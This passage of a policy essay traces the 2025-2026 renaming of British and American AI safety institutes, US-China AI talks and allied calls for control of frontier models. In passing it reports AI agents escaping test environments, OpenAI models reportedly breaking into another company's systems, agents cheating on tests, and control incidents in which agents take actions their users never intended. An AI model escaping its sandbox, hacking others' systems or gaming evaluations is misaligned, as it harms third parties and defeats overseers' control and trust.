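Khlaaf also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry. In the same release as the new name, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates, to improve public services and find economic opportunities. A minister who hopes to run public services on a company's model has a reason not to want bad news about it. However, a different government unit negotiated the agreement, and evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless its maker gives them access.

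Her objection concerns the quality of the tests, so evidence that the institute still studies the same subjects doesn't answer it. An institute could keep "loss of control" on its list of research subjects for years while its tests became easier to pass. Outsiders would need to see which releases its findings had delayed or changed to detect this, and Britain gave the institute no power to delay releases.

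### The commerce secretary's new centre

The American announcement came on 3 June 2025 and was much harsher in tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

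Companies shared their models with the institute voluntarily, and it had no power to stop anyone from releasing one. Lutnick criticized it as if it were a regulator limiting companies, so his statement is a poor guide to what he thought of its actual work.

The list of tasks below his remarks is more informative. CAISI would remain inside NIST, write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with developers, and test their models for national security risks. Its staff were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those tests would have suited the old institute, and a speech against censorship would have been very good cover for an official who wanted to save them.

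The centre also had less familiar tasks. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, report on the state of international competition, and search foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which is a trade negotiator's job. Protecting the tests does not seem to have required this, since a centre could run them without taking a position on European law.

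Two earlier subjects are missing from the new list. One is authenticating AI-generated content, which Biden's commerce department had assigned to the institute, and the other is loss of control. The word "demonstrable" may have been meant to exclude loss of control, because in June 2025 many people still regarded a model escaping its operators as a prediction rather than a demonstrated risk.

Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Members of Congress from both parties had proposed renaming the institute before Lutnick did it, which suggests that some of its supporters thought a new name would help it survive. A month later Carvao (2025),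 writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the change was "no accident" and reflected a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition.

The task list supports both MacKenzie's group and Carvao. The group cared most about whether the government would keep testing models, which it did, while Carvao was asking what the tests were for.

### What the Americans tested

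CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the renamed centre had signed agreements with three more companies by June 2026. The agreements allowed it to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before and after release. It had also renegotiated older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. The administration would not have asked three more companies for access to their models if it had only wanted to get rid of the safety institute.

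The published work was partly about China. In April 2026, according to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was one of the sixteen companies that made safety promises at Seoul in 2024, but by 2026 American officials were examining its model as a rival's product. These assessments may also have been useful for safety, since a biological weapon made with a Chinese model would be just as deadly as one made with an American model, but competition was now one of the reasons for them.

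Much of the remaining work concerned how to test AI. The centre's staff drafted advice on making test results valid and reproducible for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote on the centre's research blog about AI agents that cheat on tests. NIST also published work on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release, and the centre agreed to help the federal government evaluate AI before buying it. A safety institute under Biden could have done all of this, but so could an agency meant only to help businesses choose software, because both need to know whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

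The centre's own summary of its priorities leaned towards business. In a presentation in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

- spreading the adoption of AI through the American economy;
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

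The slide does not mention chemical or biological weapons, which Lutnick had named nine months earlier. They may have come under "secure deployment", since a slide has room for only a few words. But people put their most important work on a slide, and adoption came first on this one. This is what one would expect if the new name had begun to change the agenda as well as describe it.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

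The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, probably because of an executive order. Trump signed the order on 29 September, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies were to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

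This time officials almost certainly changed only the words. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick's department published in June 2025, in the same order, with "AI" changed to "SI" and small edits to the names of NIST's offices. The centre would still focus on demonstrable risks and guard against burdensome foreign rules.

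The order also makes word counts misleading. Campaigners such as ControlAI use "superintelligence" for the future systems they most fear, but American government documents now use it for every kind of AI. A search for the word in those documents would show a sudden rise in late 2026, which a reader might mistake for alarm.

A stable list of tasks can also be misleading, because the centre was losing its leaders while the list stayed the same. In April, the commerce department replaced its first choice for director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST then became acting director while keeping his main job.

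### A centre that stopped publishing

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems. It had assessed GLM-5.2 after the model came out on 16 June, so the halt probably came that summer, when Fall also left. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

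Reuters had published a more detailed account in October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), based on a report by The Information. It said three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the commerce department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

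The three officials would therefore answer to a man who had dismissed existential risk at the United Nations in 2025 while asking agencies to fund research on controllable AI.

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that politics could now affect the centre's findings and that officials might soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A centre whose results go straight to the president's advisers may have more influence over what a company releases, while the public learns less about the reasons for those decisions.

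The centre may also have stopped publishing reports for more ordinary reasons. It had no permanent head, some of its staff had left, and $10 million a year is very little for testing such expensive software. Its role in the government's new framework for testing models before release may also have produced results that officials considered too sensitive to publish. If the cause was a shortage of staff, neither relabelling nor drift describes it well.

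The two former officials described the reporting arrangement anonymously, to spare current staff from repercussions. That is some evidence of fear inside the centre, which the cascade account depends on. But they were afraid of being caught discussing who reported to whom, and they said nothing about colleagues hiding worries about AI. They also spoke more than a year and a half after the retreat began.

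The centre was still publishing advice on methods, so "stopped publishing" also needs some qualification. On 20 October it joined the National Security Agency and others to issue guidance on what NSA (2026) called "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions their users never intended. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives someone, such as an amateur trying to make a weapon. The reports that Congress missed were about specific models, and those are the reports that could embarrass a company.

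The October guidance is the clearest sign that the centre has worked on loss of control since Lutnick left the subject off the list. It doesn't show that staff had been quietly studying it all along. By then several agents had escaped their test environments, so the risk was demonstrable in the ordinary sense, and officials could take it up under their existing instructions.

The American outputs therefore support different answers for different kinds of work. Testing for weapons and cyberattacks survived both renamings and spread to more companies, which fits a change of name only. The trade and competition duties, the March priorities and the missing reports fit a change of purpose. Unlike Britain, the United States had no large programme on alignment or control in the months after the first renaming that would suggest the officials in charge still wanted that work and had only given it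 a safer name.

### The international network

The institutes' shared network also changed its name. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By the spring of 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST used that name when announcing its list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI.

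The old name was no longer accurate, since neither the British nor the American member was still called a "safety institute". The new one describes what the members do but not why. Measurement is useful both to a government that fears catastrophe and to one that wants to sell more software, so both can belong without agreeing on anything else.

The work seems to have changed less than the name. At their first meeting, the members presented a joint testing exercise and a common approach to assessing risks, and a list of good practices in measurement follows naturally from both. The British and American institutes also kept working together directly in 2026. However, a list of practices can't show whether the members still choose to measure the same dangers.

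Of all the renamings, this one comes closest to later movers following earlier ones, because Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" first. But a shared name has to be acceptable to every member, so one or two governments that disliked the old name could have changed it for everybody. That includes Canada, whose own institute was still called a safety institute in September 2025. Canada need not have become afraid to say "safety", or even have changed what it said at home.

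## Did official concern return in 2026, and why?

Official concern about AI partly returned between April and November 2026, so the fifth test can be applied. If officials had only been hiding their concern, they should have voiced it again soon after speaking became safer, and some should have said they had been worried all along. If they had stopped worrying, or had never been worried, they should have spoken up only after something alarmed them and, if candid, said it had changed their minds.

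Two alarming things happened in 2026. In April Anthropic revealed a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. But warnings also became safer to give over the same months, because polls showed that Americans disliked AI and the heads of leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown.

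### The order that Trump pulled

In April, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that White House officials began drafting an executive order because Mythos and other new models had made them more aware of national security risks.

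Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. He called off the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) traced the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his job as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity.

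The draft was mostly about hacking, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of models. Sacks attacked it anyway by linking it to people who fear extinction. An official who followed the story might have concluded that sounding worried about extinction could still defeat a policy fifteen months after Vance's Paris speech. But the people behind the draft hadn't hidden much. Some administration officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves new medicines.

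Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Under it, federal agencies develop a classified way to measure how capable a model is at cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from up to 90 days in the May draft.

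The review in Trump's order covers only hacking, whereas Biden's order had made reporting compulsory and also named biological weapons and escape from human control. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that Trump's order doesn't directly mention testing and gives the government's standards body only a consulting role. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials would use such an open-ended order to gain control over much more than security.

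Scientific American called the order a fundamental shift, while the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called it "far from an AI regulatory U-turn". Both descriptions are fair. In 2025 the administration had shown little interest in using executive orders to request government review of models before their release, but it now accepted that the government should look at some of them. It accepted this for only one danger, however, and only if the companies agreed.

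The German Marshall Fund gave two reasons for the change, Mythos and the coming midterm elections. Nearly twice as many American voters viewed AI negatively as positively. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the right, led a faction that wanted the government to vet models. A Republican official who had hidden a fear of AI since 2025 therefore had a new political excuse to voice it, but officials who had never worried about AI also had a new reason to start.

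### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution called the action an embargo and argued that it damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

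A government that had privately feared such models might act like this once it had an excuse, but so might one that was angry with Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A week before the withdrawal, Trump had signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic's dispute with the administration was over such limits.

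Officials may have been worried about more than Anthropic. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Even so, the administration had become willing to restrict models about two months after Mythos appeared. We would expect that timing if officials had just learned something, so it tells us little about what they believed in 2025.

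### Trump calls the danger a hoax

Trump's own remarks became harsher in September. In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. The next day, Trump attributed such warnings to unnamed "negative forces", though he accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

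Trump went further in a social media post, calling the threat to humanity a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He singled out Amodei and wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". He also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and, in Xinhua's paraphrase, to lead "safely and responsibly" (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Two days later he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

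*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely in their insistence" that American AI should accelerate without ground rules from governments. That description fit Trump's tone, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also called fears about AI overblown, and several large countries had stayed out of that week's main declaration on AI.

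Trump's post made it riskier for American executives to speak, because a president who controls prosecutors and export licences had threatened one of them by name. Amodei and Altman still briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September. If fear of Trump had been the main thing keeping people quiet, both men would probably have stayed quiet that week.

### Talking to China about guardrails

Trump dismissed the danger at home but kept discussing it with China. When reporters asked him after a summit in Beijing in May what kind of AI guardrails he and President Xi Jinping had talked about, he replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments signed nothing, but on 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's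 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later Trump pulled his executive order.

By July officials were planning US-China talks for September about the risks of both countries' frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Xi visited the White House on 24 September and said AI development must stay "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that this was the first time he and Trump had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

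The next day the White House announced a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange to follow in November. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) noted that the two sides also agreed to use Trump's preferred name, "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

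The talks don't show what Trump really thinks about the danger of AI, because he gave up very little by agreeing to them. He wanted good relations with Xi for reasons that included trade, and Xi had asked for cooperation on AI. Trump could have agreed even if he believed the danger was a hoax, or if he was worried but thought that admitting it at home would help his opponents.

### Allied leaders did not wait for Washington

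On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech at the UN, a group of leaders published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for mandatory testing of models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly a new international institution to convene states if a model's abilities crossed an agreed threshold. At Seoul in 2024, ministers had promised to work on such thresholds, but the new statement still doesn't define any.

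The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Again, not signing was little evidence that a government was unconcerned. France had organised the Security Council session on 23 September about malicious use and the risk of losing control of advanced models. Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chaired the G20.

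In November Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. Six governments initially signed the resulting declaration, which remained open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine, including Britain and Japan. Bessent took part, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

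Washington acted first on hacking, with its June order, but its allies were well ahead of it on loss of control. They called for human control just after Trump blamed warnings about loss of control on "negative forces", so they can't have been waiting for his permission.

This weakens the idea that fear of Washington had silenced them in 2025. The actions of the European Union, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands weaken it further. In June all four joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, at a summit that also produced a pro-growth statement on AI. Three months later their leaders signed the call for control, so they evidently thought they could warn about AI while courting Washington.

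Signing together may have made it easier for these leaders to express concern. A joint statement lets leaders with different thresholds speak out on the same day, and twenty governments are much harder to punish than one. We can't tell from the list of signatories whether any of them would have been willing to publish the same statement alone.

### Which danger did they name?

Officials in different capitals worried about different things. The American order in June dealt with hackers who use AI. The September statement was about AI systems that had themselves bypassed safeguards and entered other people's systems, and its signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

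The November declaration is the most explicit. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained none of this, though France hosted both meetings under the same president. The November declaration's title also includes "safety" beside "security", after the word "safety" had nearly vanished from the titles of official AI documents.

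American officials returned to the subject later and more quietly than the allied leaders. The security guidance on "SI control incidents" that CAISSI helped write appeared in October, a month after the allied leaders' statement. It was intended for technical staff, while the president was still telling the public that the larger danger was invented.

The November signatories also promised that companies would build ways to shut down their models, including during training. They promised that governments would offer confidential channels through which employees and others could report serious risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". These channels would make it less risky to voice concern, and that risk is the variable that matters in Kuran's theory. But the document sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it could not be enforced.

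Some governments also went further in these texts than in their own laws. Britain signed a declaration that supports "independent third-party evaluation", and a month later its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests. The European Union had just postponed its rules on high-risk AI by 16 months. Von der Leyen risked little at home by asking for mandatory testing, because the AI Act already required the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them.

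### Did anyone claim to have been worried all along?

Neither declaration contains a claim that its signatories were worried in 2025. The September statement begins its case with "Recently we have seen", followed by examples of AI systems evading safeguards. Macron similarly wrote in November that AI's rapid advance "poses real risks to our collective security", "as we have already seen", in the translation in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

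Officials were responding to events in these statements, which are better explained by their having learned something than by their having hidden a fear. By the autumn of 2026, these leaders also stood to gain from claiming foresight, but they did not.

The leaders had reasons not to admit to earlier worries, however. A leader who says she was worried throughout 2025 will soon have to explain why she said nothing. A joint statement is also a poor place for such an admission, since everyone who signs has to accept every sentence. The other prediction was not borne out either, because none of these leaders said that they had changed their minds. Politicians tend to present a new position as a sensible reaction to new facts, whatever they thought before.

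We can't learn much about 2025 from most of the signatories. Only ten of the 20 countries had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and Norway and Finland, which led the new effort, were not among them. Several leaders, including Merz and Carney, took office after Bletchley. Burnham is also new to his job, so his interest in a global agreement doesn't reveal a view his predecessor had hidden.

Von der Leyen is again the best case. She quoted a warning of extinction in 2023, left it out in Paris in 2025, and signed a call for human control in 2026. Part of that call relies on warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and similar warnings were available to her in February 2025. She may have wanted to repeat them then but thought it unwise. But the examples of AI systems breaking into real computers were new, with no equivalent in 2025. Her signature is equally compatible with a fear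 she had suppressed for a year and a half and with one that returned when the news got worse.

### A forecast that the mood would change

In the week of the Paris summit in 2025, when many people thought AI safety was finished as a political subject, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that the vibes "will shift again" and that he expected the consensus in 2026 "to again be quite different". He reasoned that opinion about AI had changed every year since 2022, and that big swings in mood tend to go too far. His example was Covid, which people first wrongly dismissed and then wrongly expected to transform society permanently.

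He was right about the direction, as the November declaration shows. He also expected opinion to settle between the extremes, which reasonably describes a year when leaders asked for testing and incident reports but few proposed stopping anything. The largest exception is the American president, who was at least as dismissive in September 2026 as Vance had been in Paris.

Wildeford's forecast was not very demanding, though. He gave no probability and didn't say how to measure a consensus, and if the mood really does change every year, predicting another change is fairly safe. More importantly, he argued from the pattern of past swings and didn't say that officials were hiding their fears. Moods can swing because people learn, because governments change or because a subject becomes fashionable, so his success doesn't favour Kuran's explanation over the others. He also predicted that France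 would "eventually come to regret" ignoring the International AI Safety Report. Macron has since changed his emphasis but hasn't expressed regret.

### When evidence and costs move together

The ideal test would be a year in which speaking became safer and nothing new happened. 2026 was nothing like that.

| Period in 2026 | New evidence | Cost of voicing concern | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
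| April to June | Mythos finds serious software flaws | Lower with voters, but Sacks could still attack a draft as the work of "doomers" | Trump signs a voluntary order on hacking |
| July to September | OpenAI's models escape a test and hack Hugging Face; Anthropic and Google also disclose incidents | Lower because AI executives join the warnings, higher because Trump threatens one of them | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission call for human control |
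| October and November | Public attention to the incidents continues | Lower after most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lose their races | Nine governments name loss of control; Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" |

An incident also changes officials' incentives to speak, even if it doesn't make them more worried. In the invented example from earlier, voicing concern carries a four-point penalty. An official who is as worried as anyone can be, and whose colleagues are all silent, gains 10 points of integrity by speaking and loses 4, for a total of 6. She gets 10 points of reputation for staying silent, so she says nothing. Suppose an AI system then hacks a well-known company, and officials who still say nothing lose 5 points because they start to look negligent. Silence is now worth 5 points and speaking is still worth 6, so she speaks.

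With private concern spread evenly, the most worried 5% of officials speak first. Each group that joins makes speaking more attractive to the next, until everyone has joined, including officials who were never worried. An observer who saw an alarming event followed by a wave of concern would naturally conclude that the officials had learned something, though in this example none of them had.

The order of events in 2026 still helps a little, because allied leaders' statements followed the evidence more closely than the political mood in Washington. By mid-June Washington had signed its order, and American voters were uneasy about AI. Leaders who privately feared losing control of AI therefore had a fairly good opportunity to say so at the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from child safety, the AI discussions there centred on supply chains,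 infrastructure and the sharing of incidents. Allied leaders made their joint appeal for control in September, after OpenAI's models had escaped and while Trump was more hostile.

The comparison isn't clean, because the United States took part in the talks in Évian and could have kept a warning out of any common text. The written consultation before the UN's dialogue on AI in July is a useful check, since governments answered for themselves. It drew more than 1,500 submissions over six months. Most groups ranked safety first, while governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI. Many of those governments represent poor countries with good reason to want more access to the technology, so the ranking doesn't mean that they thought AI was safe. But it doesn't suggest that many officials had fears about AI that they were waiting for an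 excuse to voice.

American civil servants who stopped discussing AI safety in 2025 may have been hiding their views the most, but they still work for a president who calls the threat to humanity a hoax. Speaking may have become less risky for a German chancellor or a French president, but it is hard to argue that it has for these civil servants, so we can't yet count their silence as evidence for or against the cascade account.
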